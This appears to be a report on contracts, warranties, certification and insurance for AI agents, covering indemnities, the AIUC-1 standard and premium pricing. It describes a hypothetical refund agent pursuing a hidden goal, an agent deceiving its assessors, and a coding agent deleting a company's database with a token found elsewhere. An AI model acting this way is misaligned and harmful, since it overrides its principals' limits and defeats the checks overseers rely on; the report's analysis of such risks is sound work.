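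Microsoft requires more of customers who can configure a product's safety systems. Under a version of its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* whose newest requirement dates from May 2024, they must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test their product for copied content and keep the test report. For text and code from Azure OpenAI, they must also switch on specified filters. A customer who asks Microsoft to take over a lawsuit must prove it met these requirements. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), written by a licensing adviser, the requirements apply even to customers who leave the default settings alone. Microsoft can change the requirements without changing the contract, though it generally gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard in an existing service.

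A model provider's indemnity may not cover the deployer. Anthropic promises to defend its customer and that customer's personnel, successors and assigns, but not the customer's own customers. If the retailer bought its agent from a vendor that uses Claude, the vendor would be Anthropic's customer, and the retailer would depend on whatever the vendor had promised. One agent vendor, IPsoft, excludes infringement claims over AI output from its indemnity.

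In April, Google Cloud (2026) listed its platform for building agents among the services its indemnity covers, provided the customer uses a generally available version of the model. The indemnity covers only intellectual property claims, so it does not protect customers against other claims over what an agent does.

### Liability caps

Providers treat copyright claims differently from nearly everything else in the contract. Anthropic's indemnity has no cap. For other claims, Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement also has an uncapped indemnity for output and limits liability for most other claims to 12 months' payments.

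Suppose the retailer builds the refund agent itself and pays a provider $60,000 a year for the model. The agent then issues $400,000 in refunds by mistake. Even if an arbitrator held the provider responsible for the whole loss, the retailer would recover at most $60,000. If the arbitrator classed the refunds as an indirect loss, the retailer would recover nothing. Low caps are a particular problem with agents, which can cost little to run but control large sums. Anthropic's list of exclusions includes lost data, which was PocketOS's main loss.

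Beta services carry even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for them at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and offer no indemnity. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes all liability for beta services. A deployer that tries a new agent feature before its general release therefore has almost no claim against the provider if the feature goes wrong.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's terms list no such exception, though they limit liability only as far as the law allows. A customer harmed by a model's hidden goal might try to use OpenAI's exception, but the negligence or misconduct would have to be OpenAI's own. The customer would probably need evidence that OpenAI knew of the goal, or recklessly ignored signs of it, when it released the model.

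### Wrong outputs and unauthorised actions

The indemnities that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google publish for AI output cover intellectual property claims, but not losses from a wrong answer or an unauthorised payment. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private, but a business that accepts the standard contract bears these losses itself, except for any amount it can recover under the contract's liability cap.

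Anthropic provides its services "as is" and does not warrant that output is accurate or complete. It makes customers responsible for deciding whether output suits their purposes and whether a human should review it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement warrants only that the services will work, in all material respects, as the documentation describes, and it expressly does not guarantee accuracy.

OpenAI's 2026 terms include a section on "dots", its name for its autonomous agents, and related features. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors contract changes, dates the section to 30 September. Customers are responsible for the actions these agents take on their behalf, including transactions, and for setting suitable limits and reviewing what the agents do. They must also monitor their accounts and report errors to the bank or payment provider.

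A customer might argue that a payment serving an agent's hidden goal was not made on the customer's behalf. But the same section leaves the customer to decide what access and authority the agent has, and the liability cap would remain even if the argument succeeded.

Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design, development and use of any agent they create with its AI services. Hiring Microsoft's consultants to build the agent changes little. SAMexpert reports that since August 2026 the default terms have provided no warranty for the code, designs and agents that consultants deliver, even if the customer paid for them. Microsoft promises only that its consultants will work with professional care. If they do not, the customer has 90 days to complain, and Microsoft will either redo the work or refund the price.

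In some cases the customer has to indemnify the provider. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer must cover OpenAI's costs and damages from third-party claims related to applications the customer builds on OpenAI's services, and the liability cap does not apply. If a retailer's agent falsely accused a shopper of fraud and the shopper sued OpenAI, the retailer could have to pay for OpenAI's defence. Microsoft requires a similar indemnity for "high-risk use", where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone or cause physical or environmental damage. The customer must pay even if the third party claims that Microsoft was negligent.

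Providers have some justification for treating copyright differently. They choose the training data and build the filters, so they can influence how often a model infringes. They have less influence over the damage an agent does, because the customer decides which accounts and files it can reach. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes, in discussing pricing, that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. But the disclaimers also cover defects in the model itself, and the customer's control over permissions does not explain why it should bear those losses when the provider is better placed to find the defects.

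### How a performance warranty works

A performance warranty needs a target that both sides can measure, a measurement period and a rule for calculating the payment. Munich Re's *aiSure* explains that a vendor might insure those payments because a warranty makes customers more willing to buy but also puts a liability on the vendor's balance sheet.

Deighan and Diesinger (2025) interviewed Peter Bärnreuther, a Munich Re underwriter, about guarantees of this kind for *Insuring Non-Determinism*. One vendor guaranteed that its software would detect every fault in solar panels and raise no false alarms. In practice, this is a promise to pay for errors rather than a claim that the software is perfect. If a customer reports a missed fault with proof, the vendor pays the customer and then claims the money from Munich Re. Bärnreuther says the guarantee increased the vendor's sales, but he gives no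 figures.

Another vendor estimates the health of electric-vehicle batteries from data, without physical tests. If an estimate is wrong by more than 2 percent, the vendor pays the customer eight times the fee for assessing that battery. A fixed multiple is easy to calculate, and the customer does not have to prove how much it lost. But the payment may differ greatly from the loss. For example, a customer that paid a $50 fee and overpaid for the battery by $3,000 would receive $400.

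Munich Re has also insured a guarantee of 99.9 percent performance in detecting credit-card fraud. Fraud detection suits a warranty because frequent fraud attempts give the insurer plenty of data for testing the model. Armilla sold AI performance warranties before it moved into liability insurance.

A warranty can also cover a customer-service agent if the parties agree on what counts as a correct resolution, who decides, and how to treat different kinds of requests. An agent could resolve 95 percent of all cases correctly but only 70 percent of those in Spanish, and a single overall target would hide the difference. *Insuring AI*, by Prosiegel, another Munich Re underwriter, lists variation across subsets and over time among the data the company reviews before it insures a model.

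### A 95 percent guarantee

Suppose a vendor guarantees that its agent will resolve 95 percent of a retailer's cases correctly over a year, and promises to pay $10 for each error beyond the 5 percent allowed. The agent handles 100,000 cases and gets 91 percent right. The guarantee allowed 5,000 errors and the agent made 9,000, so the vendor owes $40,000 for the extra 4,000.

If each error cost the retailer $50 on average, its total loss would be $450,000, and the payment would cover about 9 percent of it. The 4,000 errors above the allowance would alone account for $200,000 of the loss. A contract could instead require the vendor to pay for all 9,000 errors once it missed the target, which would raise the payment to $90,000. But the vendor would then owe nothing at 95 percent and about $50,000 just below it, giving both sides a strong reason to argue over a few cases.

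The measuring period also affects how much the vendor owes. Suppose the agent got 97 percent of cases right in the first half of the year and 85 percent in the second, with 50,000 cases in each half. The average is still 91 percent, so under an annual guarantee the vendor still owes $40,000. If the contract measured each half separately, the first half's results could not offset the second's. The second half would fall 5,000 cases short, and the vendor would owe $50,000.

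Checking all 100,000 cases would be expensive, so the parties might check a random sample. If they checked 400 and found 91 percent correct, the true figure would probably lie between about 88.2 and 93.8 percent. That would be enough to show that the vendor missed its 95 percent target, but the payment could reasonably range from $12,000 to $68,000. If they checked only 100 and found the same rate, the range would include 95 percent, so the vendor could plausibly claim to have kept its promise. The contract should therefore specify the sample size and how the parties will use the result.

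### Paying for each resolution

Vendors of customer-service agents, including Intercom and Sierra, have offered a weaker form of performance warranty through outcome-based pricing. The customer pays for each case the agent resolves instead of for each employee who uses the software, so the vendor earns no fee when the agent fails to resolve a case.

The fee is usually much smaller than the harm an error can cause. At $1 per correct resolution, the vendor in the example would earn $91,000 at 91 percent accuracy and $95,000 at 95 percent. Missing the 95 percent level would cost it $4,000 in fees, a tenth of what it would owe under the warranty. The retailer would not pay for the failed cases, but it would get no compensation for their consequences.

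The definition of a resolution can weaken the incentive further. If a case counts as resolved whenever the customer leaves without asking for a human, the vendor earns its fee even when the customer leaves believing a wrong answer. An agent that grants improper refunds would score especially well, because customers rarely ask for more help after getting money they were not owed. The retailer would pay $1 for each mistaken refund on top of the refund. It could avoid this by having someone check a sample of resolved cases against company policy and withholding the fee for those that violated it.

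### What a guarantee reveals about an agent

A guarantee can give a buyer information as well as compensation. Suppose two vendors sell similar agents. One knows that its agent gets 96 percent of cases right, and the other knows that its agent gets 91 percent. The retailer doesn't know which agent is better, but it would pay $20,000 more for one with the 95 percent guarantee described above. The first vendor can offer the guarantee and expect to pay no penalties. The second would gain $20,000 in price but lose $40,000 in penalties, so it should decline. The retailer can then infer which agent is better from which vendor offers the guarantee, an effect economists call signalling.

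The signal works only if the penalty is large enough. At $2 per case, the weaker vendor would owe $8,000 and still come out $12,000 ahead, so both vendors would offer the guarantee and the retailer would learn nothing from it. A low cap on the total payment would have the same effect.

When vendors insure their guarantees, the insurer has to know how reliable each agent is. If it charged both vendors the same $5,000 premium and paid all their penalties, the weaker vendor would gain $15,000 by offering the guarantee. The insurer can prevent this by testing the agents and charging the weaker vendor more, but the guarantee's value as a signal then depends on how good the tests are. Bärnreuther compares Munich Re's backing to a stamp of approval from the German testing company TÜV Süd, except that Munich Re also pays if the model fails. That gives Munich Re a good reason to test carefully. A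 vendor with full insurance also has less reason to fix its agent after the sale than one that has to bear part of each loss.

Even a large penalty gives information only about the quantity the contract measures. A vendor that must reach a target for correct resolutions will work on that target and may neglect privacy or the size of the agent's worst mistakes. Similarly, the uncapped copyright indemnities show that providers are willing to bear the cost of copyright claims under specified conditions, not that they trust their models in general.

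A guarantee is also limited by what the vendor knows about its own agent. A vendor that wrongly believes its agent gets 96 percent of cases right will offer the guarantee in good faith. Bärnreuther describes a model failure that neither the vendor nor Munich Re had foreseen. A model for detecting credit-card fraud had learned that short-notice hotel bookings were a good indication of fraud. When Covid lockdowns came, many honest customers began making such bookings. The model's errors increased, the vendor could not retrain it fast enough, and Munich Re paid several small claims.

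That model had no hidden goal, only a learned rule that worked well until circumstances changed. Its good results before then did not indicate that it would fail. Even if circumstances stayed the same, a hidden goal could cause errors without breaching a guarantee, as long as those errors stayed within the 5 percent that the contract allows.

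## How certification standards test an agent

A guarantee covers one measured quantity, such as the share of cases an agent resolves correctly. A certificate can cover more, because the assessor may also examine what the agent can access, who can change it and what the vendor will do after a failure. AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, is a standard written specifically for agents, and the ElevenLabs insurance policy depends on it.

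AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reproduces the requirements and controls in the 15 July 2026 version of the standard. AIUC wrote it for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system and was consulting on AI.

### One certification from start to finish

Suppose the vendor of the retailer's refund agent applies for an AIUC-1 certificate. The vendor first defines the scope, meaning the system that the certificate will cover. Sigman (2026) reports in *What is AIUC-1?* that companies with several agents typically start with those that have the most autonomy, handle the most sensitive data or could do the most damage if they failed. Sigman works for Schellman, an auditing firm that sells AIUC-1 audits.

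The vendor has a lot of freedom at this stage. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data flows and uses the assessors will examine. The refund vendor could certify a version that explains the refund policy and leave out the version that sends money. AIUC also treats some requirements as optional, including C007, under which the system alerts a human to high-risk output, and C009, under which users can pause, stop or redirect the agent.

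AIUC's staff then compare the vendor's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and help the vendor add what is missing. For the refund agent, that might mean capping payments or writing a plan for handling mistaken refunds.

Next, AIUC tests the agent. According to Sigman, the tests imitate real attacks and check for hallucinations, prompt injection, data leaks, harmful output and unsafe tool calls. A tool call is a model's request to use other software, such as a payment system. Sensiba, an auditing firm with provisional accreditation from AIUC, says the tests use thousands of adversarial prompts. The tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its intended scope. AIUC's submission to the FSB gives the example of an unauthorised refund. The report records the pass criteria, the findings, any fixes and the remaining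 risk.

In the last step, an accredited auditor examines evidence that the vendor's controls exist and work. Sensiba says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC reviews the assessment and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first accredited auditor. BSI, the British standards body, advertises its certification service in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

Sigman estimates that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin, a vendor of customer-service agents, gives a range of four to ten weeks in *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin adds that a certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent goes through technical tests at least every three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

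The agent may change between tests. If the refund vendor switches to a new language model, it must first run internal tests (requirement C002) and get approval from a designated person in its own organisation (E004). The next outside test might be almost three months away.

### What the requirements contain

The July version has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
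|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; prevent leaks of personal information |
| B. Security | 10 | Test resistance to prompt injection; prevent unauthorised actions |
| C. Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope output; test before release |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations; restrict unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures; keep logs; assess suppliers |
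| F. Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that the vendor should take and usually some that it may take. For D001, which deals with hallucinations, the vendor should use available fact-checking tools, flag low-confidence answers, and require sources for factual claims. It may also display confidence levels or disclaimers. Trout and colleagues list among the safeguards groundedness filters, which are software that checks whether the agent's source documents support its answer. D002 adds tests by outside experts at least every three months.

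A groundedness filter might have stopped Air Canada's chatbot from inventing a refund policy, because the airline's documents would not have supported the answer. It would help less if a company's documents were out of date, because it could pass a wrong answer that matched them.

Neither D001 nor D002 sets a maximum hallucination rate for an agent to pass. Under D002, the scope and method of testing depend on the risks identified for each system. A buyer who wants to know a certified agent's hallucination rate would have to ask for the test results.

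D003 covers tool calls, which matter most for an agent that handles money. The vendor should restrict the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call before it runs, cap the rate and value of transactions, and log every call. A cap would limit the damage from improper refunds, but improper refunds below the cap would look like ordinary tool calls. Analyzing the agent's patterns of tool use might show that customers who leave good reviews get more refunds, but D003 makes this analysis optional.

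Other requirements concern the vendor's organisation more than its agent. Under E003, for example, the vendor must have a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss. The plan must name the people responsible and explain how they will contain the problem and tell customers. Such a plan could reduce the losses from an incident, but it would not make the agent hallucinate less.

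### Additions for coding agents

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in the January 2026 version. The July version adds A008, on passwords and other secrets, and B010, on the security of code an agent writes.

*Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), by Lovable and AIUC, gives some of the reasons for covering coding agents. Lovable sells a platform that lets people with no programming background build software by describing what they want. Companies use such tools for products that customers rely on, as well as for prototypes. Someone who cannot read code is unlikely to notice that an agent has left a password in it.

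Under A008, the vendor should detect passwords and access tokens in what users type, keep them out of generated code, and store them securely when the agent needs them to connect to other services. Under B010, the vendor should steer the agent towards established methods for handling logins and database queries, and guard against unsafe dependencies, which are packages of other people's code that a program relies on. AIUC's examples include checking that a package exists before the agent adds it. Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for someone to install it.

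Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, now has an AIUC-1 certificate. ConductAtlas (2026) detected the certification claim on Cursor's security page on 27 August. The new requirements would have addressed only part of what went wrong. A008 mainly covers secrets that users provide or that end up in generated code, but Cursor's agent found the token it used in an unrelated file. B006 is more relevant because it requires vendors to restrict agents to approved services and monitor attempts to go beyond them. Human approval might have stopped the deletion, but D003 lets vendors choose whether to require it, even for sensitive operations.

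Because the standard changes often, two current certificates can be based on different requirements. An agent certified in January did not have to meet A008 or B010 at the time. AIUC recommends that the record of an assessment identify the version of the criteria, so buyers have good reason to ask which version was used.

### Deception, hidden goals and the underlying model

The July text mentions deception only as a type of harmful output, alongside offensive content, bias and angry responses. Under C003, vendors should filter deceptive information, and C010 requires outside experts to test for it every quarter. These tests could catch an agent that tells customers falsehoods, but they are less suited to catching one that deceives its assessors.

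None of the requirements or controls mentions hidden goals or evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. None requires the vendor to find out what behaviour the model provider rewarded in training. In the refund case from the opening section, knowing that training had rewarded good reviews would have been the most useful warning of what the agent later did.

Several requirements come close to addressing undeclared objectives. According to LatticeFlow AI's summary of the January version, B006 restricts an agent's actions to those consistent with its "declared objectives". The July text refers instead to "intended scope and authorized privileges". An assessor can use either wording to object to an action that breaks the rules, but neither provides a method for finding an undeclared objective behind actions that comply.

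E006 requires vendors to assess their model providers, but the assessment covers data handling, personal information, security and legal compliance. E017, which AIUC treats as optional, calls for documents such as model cards, in which providers describe their models. These may cover training or alignment tests if the provider chose to publish that information. B008 suggests checking that nobody has tampered with a model file. This could expose an attacker's changes, but not a goal that arose in the provider's own training, because that goal would be part of the genuine file.

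F001 and F002 require the model provider's test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which concern what people could use the model to do. AIUC could also require the provider's results from tests for hidden goals. A vendor could easily meet this requirement if the provider had published those results, but their value would depend on whether the tests can detect a hidden goal.

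AIUC advises the FSB against relying on the reasoning a model displays. It argues that this reasoning may differ from the steps the model actually took, so keeping a transcript can create false assurance. It recommends keeping records of what the agent read, which tools it called, which permissions it used and what happened as a result. Investigators can verify these records, which would be valuable after a loss, but the records don't explain why the agent acted as it did.

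AIUC also argues, correctly, that testing a model alone cannot show whether a company has set up its agent safely. But testing the agent in one company's configuration also leaves questions about the model unanswered. If several hundred certified agents run on one model with a hidden goal that the tests cannot detect, all of their certifications will have missed it. In its submission, AIUC similarly warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

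### Performance or process

A standard can base its pass mark on how a system performs or on whether the company follows a process. Trout and colleagues compare this to a car inspection, where an inspector can measure whether the car stops within a certain distance or just check that it has brakes. Similarly, someone assessing an agent can count how many attacks succeed or check that the vendor has a safeguard against them.

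The paper compares AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks, and concludes that it is the only one of the four based on performance. Four of the authors, including the lead author, list AIUC as their affiliation. To reduce the effect of this conflict of interest, they applied the same criteria to all four and relied on the published texts. The other co-authors reviewed the comparison for accuracy and fairness but took no position on AIUC-1's merits.

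| Standard or framework | What it contains on hallucination | What a pass depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No mention; a general control on verification and validation | Whether the company has a suitable management process; testing required, no score set |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Names it as "confabulation" and recommends safeguards | There is no certificate to pass |
| STAR for AI | No specific control; a general one on checking output | Whether the controls are in place; testing required, no score set |
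| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards and quarterly outside tests | Controls and, according to Trout and colleagues, benchmark scores |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Its control on verification and validation requires an organisation to define and document how it checks its systems. If the refund agent invented a policy in 8 percent of its answers, the vendor could still obtain the certificate, provided it had a documented testing procedure, followed it and recorded the result. The auditor might question whether the vendor was managing the problem, but the standard sets no maximum hallucination rate.

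Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample scope statement for certifying the "Artificial Intelligence Management System" that governs a company's role as an AI provider. The sample mentions the company's platform, but the certificate covers the management system around it, which may surprise a buyer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. It is voluntary guidance, and nobody certifies companies against it. A supplement on generative AI suggests ways to measure and reduce hallucination. A vendor can honestly say it follows the framework whether its agent invents policies in 8 percent of answers or 1 percent.

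STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, and focuses on cybersecurity. Trout and colleagues rate its technical guidance as highly detailed, but detailed guidance is not a performance threshold. CSA asks auditors to make many checks on records. Its *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* tells them to look for records of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and for independent audits at least once a year. *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* has them confirm that audit policies exist, that senior managers have approved them and that staff have been trained. *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* usefully adds that deployers should not rely solely on their providers' audits. An auditor could make all these checks without learning how often an agent hallucinates.

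AIUC-1 examines the agent itself more closely, but it too is partly a process standard. Six of its 51 requirements are for outside tests of the system, covering adversarial attacks, harmful output, out-of-scope output, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations and tool calls. Most of the others are for policies, plans, records or safeguards. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. Trout and colleagues say that certification also requires reaching certain benchmarks, but the July list of requirements and controls doesn't include the passing scores. Publishing them would let buyers judge how demanding the benchmarks are.

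Process standards have some advantages. A company can apply ISO/IEC 42001 to every AI system it owns, and the standard will not change every quarter. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome, and "something of a moving target". Good management may also catch problems that nobody thought to test for. But companies can earn a process certificate by keeping good records, so a customer choosing between two certified refund agents learns little about the accuracy of either. The customer would learn more from a performance test, though only about behaviour under test conditions.

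### Who checks the certifier

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. According to Sigman, it also helps applicants fix shortcomings before it tests them. The vendor chooses the scope and the auditor. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step.

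Issuing more certificates makes AIUC's standard more widely recognised and gives AIUC more potential insurance customers. If it fails many applicants, vendors may turn to an easier certificate. Auditors also have an incentive to pass vendors, because they want to be hired again next year. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, which helped to inflate the ratings.

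AIUC's investors may create another conflict of interest. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's 2025 seed round, and many of the agents that vendors might want to certify run on Anthropic's models. This gives buyers a reason to want an outside body to supervise AIUC, particularly if the standard later includes tests of the underlying models, but it does not show that AIUC has favoured anyone.

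A firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001 can obtain accreditation from a separate body, which checks the firm's competence and impartiality. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, requires the certifier to identify conflicts of interest continually, show how it removes or reduces them, and document any remaining risk. During an audit, the certifier may point out opportunities for improvement, but to avoid the appearance of consultancy, it must not recommend specific solutions. AIUC's help with closing gaps appears to go well beyond what this rule allows. The auditors may also be involved in the preparation, since Sensiba tells prospective clients that they will work with an accredited auditor throughout the process, including to identify gaps.

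Outside accreditation does not remove every conflict of interest, because companies still choose and pay their ISO certifiers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2, a common report on a vendor's general security controls, yet Zeltser says that auditors have threatened SOC 2's credibility by promising "fast and easy" reports.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money. The strength of this argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose that approving a doubtful agent brings a certifier $50,000 in fees and commission but adds $200,000 in expected claims beyond what the premium covers. A certifier that pays all of those claims loses $150,000 by approving the agent, while one that pays 10 percent of them gains $30,000. In this example, the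 certifier has a financial reason to refuse only if it pays more than a quarter of those claims.

AIUC has not given the FSB the figure needed for this calculation. Its statement of interest discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance, but does not mention its insurance business or its share of any claim. The announcement of the ElevenLabs policy does not name an insurer, so it does not show who would pay claims either. If other companies supply all the capital, they would pay the claims after a bad year, while AIUC would lose future business and perhaps some commission. That could still encourage AIUC to be careful, since an insurer can stop working with an intermediary whose customers keep having losses. But the incentive would be weaker and slower to take effect than the founders' argument suggests.

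The argument also does not apply to every certificate. If a vendor gets certified but buys no insurance from AIUC, AIUC pays nothing when the agent fails. If a policy excludes defects in the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend, the prospect of paying claims would give AIUC no reason to look for those defects, even if it bore every loss the policy covered.

AIUC could answer much of this criticism by publishing its share of claims and the loss record of certified agents, and by letting an independent body accredit its auditors. It could also have another firm run some of the technical tests. If the two testers disagreed about an agent, buyers would learn more than they would from one certificate, although neither tester would notice a flaw in a method they shared.

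### When a certificate has legal force

Trout and colleagues note that in cyber insurance, a lapsed or misrepresented security certification can lead to a dispute over coverage, and they expect AI standards to play a similar role. A vendor whose policy depended on AIUC-1 could therefore put its coverage at risk by missing a quarterly test. After a loss, the insurer would have reason to check that the certificate was still valid on the day it happened.

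Certification has a more limited effect in court. Trout and colleagues argue that, under US common law, it will almost never decide a negligence case on its own. Courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. A vendor's audit records may help show that it took reasonable care, but they may also show that it knew of a weakness and didn't fix it. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to NIST's framework rather than ISO/IEC 42001, because courts have already looked to NIST's cybersecurity framework in this way. If they are right, NIST's framework, which nobody can certify against, may matter more in a lawsuit than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

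Legislators could give certificates more legal force. Trout and colleagues describe one proposal in which a government would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that write a standard and test products against it. A company whose product passed would be legally presumed to have met its duty of care. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work.

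California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give developers of certified systems some protection against claims for personal injury or property damage. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors.

A licensing system would address part of the independence problem, since a public authority would supervise the certifiers. But a weak standard would also do more harm. Trout and colleagues warn that a legislature could lock in a standard that has little to do with actual risk or that companies can easily game. Suppose the refund agent's vendor had a certificate that created a presumption of reasonable care, and the agent then caused losses because of a hidden goal that the certifier had never tested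 for. The people it harmed would have to overcome the presumption, even though the certificate contained no evidence about the cause of their loss. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the protection to the risks that the certifier tested.

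## How underwriters calculate a premium

A certificate shows only whether an agent passed, so an insurer still has to work out a price in dollars. Its actuaries usually start with how often losses occur (frequency) and how much each one costs (severity). They adjust the result for the deductible and the limit, then add a loading, an extra charge for the risk of an unusually bad year. In established lines such as car insurance, frequency and severity come from years of claims. AI agents have almost no claims history, and Trout and colleagues expect any history to go out of date quickly because the length of task an agent can finish alone is doubling roughly every four months. The published pricing methods differ mainly in what they use instead of claims.

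### From error rate to price

Suppose a large retailer's agent carries out one million tasks a year, one task in 10,000 causes a loss, and each loss costs $5,000. The retailer can expect 100 losses a year, costing $500,000 in total. If the losses are independent, their number will fall between about 80 and 120 in 19 years out of 20, so the annual cost is fairly predictable.

If there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a fault in the underlying model that makes errors 100 times as common, the expected annual loss rises to $995,000. In a fault year, the agent causes 10,000 losses, which cost $50 million in total. The fault accounts for half of the expected loss, yet there is a 90 percent chance that a whole decade passes without it.

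The contract determines how much of this the insurer pays. Suppose the policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, both applied to the year's total losses.

| | Ordinary year (99 percent) | Fault year (1 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total losses | $500,000 | $50,000,000 | $995,000 |
| Insurer pays | $400,000 | $5,000,000 | $446,000 |
| Retailer bears | $100,000 | $45,000,000 | $549,000 |

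The premium therefore has to start from $446,000. The fault accounts for only $46,000 of that, because in a fault year the retailer bears the $45 million of loss above the policy limit.

### When every policyholder has the same bad year

Suppose the insurer sells this policy to 200 similar companies. Pooling works well for ordinary errors. One company's annual losses typically differ from the expected amount by about $50,000, but the average across all 200 differs from it by only about $3,500. Pooling would also work for model faults if they struck each company independently. The insurer could then expect about two faults a year across the pool, and eight or more in only about one year in a thousand.

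If all 200 companies use the same model, however, the fault affects them all in the same year. Their losses come to $10 billion before limits, and the insurer owes $1 billion. Premiums that just covered expected claims would bring in $89 million a year. This is accumulation risk, and selling more policies does not remove it, because going from 200 policies to 400 doubles both the premium income and the amount the insurer owes in a fault year.

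*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for this. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches q(1 − q)(S − I)², where q is the probability of the shared fault, S is the average loss in a fault year and I is the average loss in an ordinary year. In the example, q is 0.01 and the two averages differ by $4.6 million. However many policies the insurer sells, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stays above about $458,000 per policy, which is more than the expected claim.

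To be sure of paying $1 billion in claims, the insurer needs about $900 million in capital beyond its expected claims. If its investors want 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk, the capital costs $72 million a year, or $360,000 per policy. Charging for this raises the price from $446,000 to $806,000 before expenses and profit.

The premium depends heavily on the estimated chance of a fault. Trout and colleagues note that capital rules typically require insurers to withstand a loss that should occur only once in 200 years. A fault with a 1 percent annual chance should occur once in 100 years, so the insurer would have to hold capital for it. If the insurer estimated the chance at 0.4 percent, or once in 250 years, it would have to hold almost none. Nobody has enough experience with language models to tell these two probabilities apart.

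An insurer can spread its business across several models. If its 200 policyholders were divided equally among four models, a fault in one would cost $250 million instead of $1 billion, although faults would occur about four times as often. But three providers account for most deployments, so there are few independent models to choose from. According to Trout and colleagues, it helps that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup is less useful when a model gives bad answers than when it goes offline, because the developer may not know to switch.

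Many deployers could also suffer losses at once for reasons other than a shared model. Three companies supply roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing that agents run on, a single court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable, and researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. A provider can also change the risk for all its customers by updating its model. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, and reversed the update a week later because users found it sycophantic. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation risk from AI low or manageable for now, and report that insurers control it with exclusions and low limits.

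### Where private cover runs out

If 1,000 companies like the retailer used the faulty model, their losses would reach $50 billion. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about that size and virtually none for larger ones. They compare the smaller kind to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed computers around the world and cost the United States some tens of billions of dollars. They compare the larger kind to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost roughly $150 billion, and to the Covid pandemic.

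The reason is extreme accumulation. When one event can cost more than all other claims combined, each new policy adds more exposure to that event than premium to pay for it. The $50 billion figure is a rule of thumb, not a calculation based on insurers' capital. It is also the total damage, of which insurers might owe only a small part. If each of the 1,000 companies had a $5 million limit, insurers would pay $5 billion and the companies would bear the other $45 billion. For larger disasters, the paper discusses industry mutuals and government backstops.

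### Estimating errors from past performance

Munich Re, which sells performance cover, assesses a model in two steps, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It first examines how the customer built, monitors and updates the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform in future. The quality and stability of the model's performance determine the premium.

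Prosiegel compares insuring AI predictions to reinsurance. A reinsurer covers the risk that claims on a portfolio of policies will exceed the expected level. Munich Re likewise insures "errors above expectation" in a portfolio of predictions. The underwriter therefore needs to estimate both the expected error rate and how far the actual rate might rise above it.

Past performance is a good guide only if the future resembles the past. Prosiegel distinguishes two ways the future may differ: covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, and concept drift, where the relation between an input and its correct answer changes.

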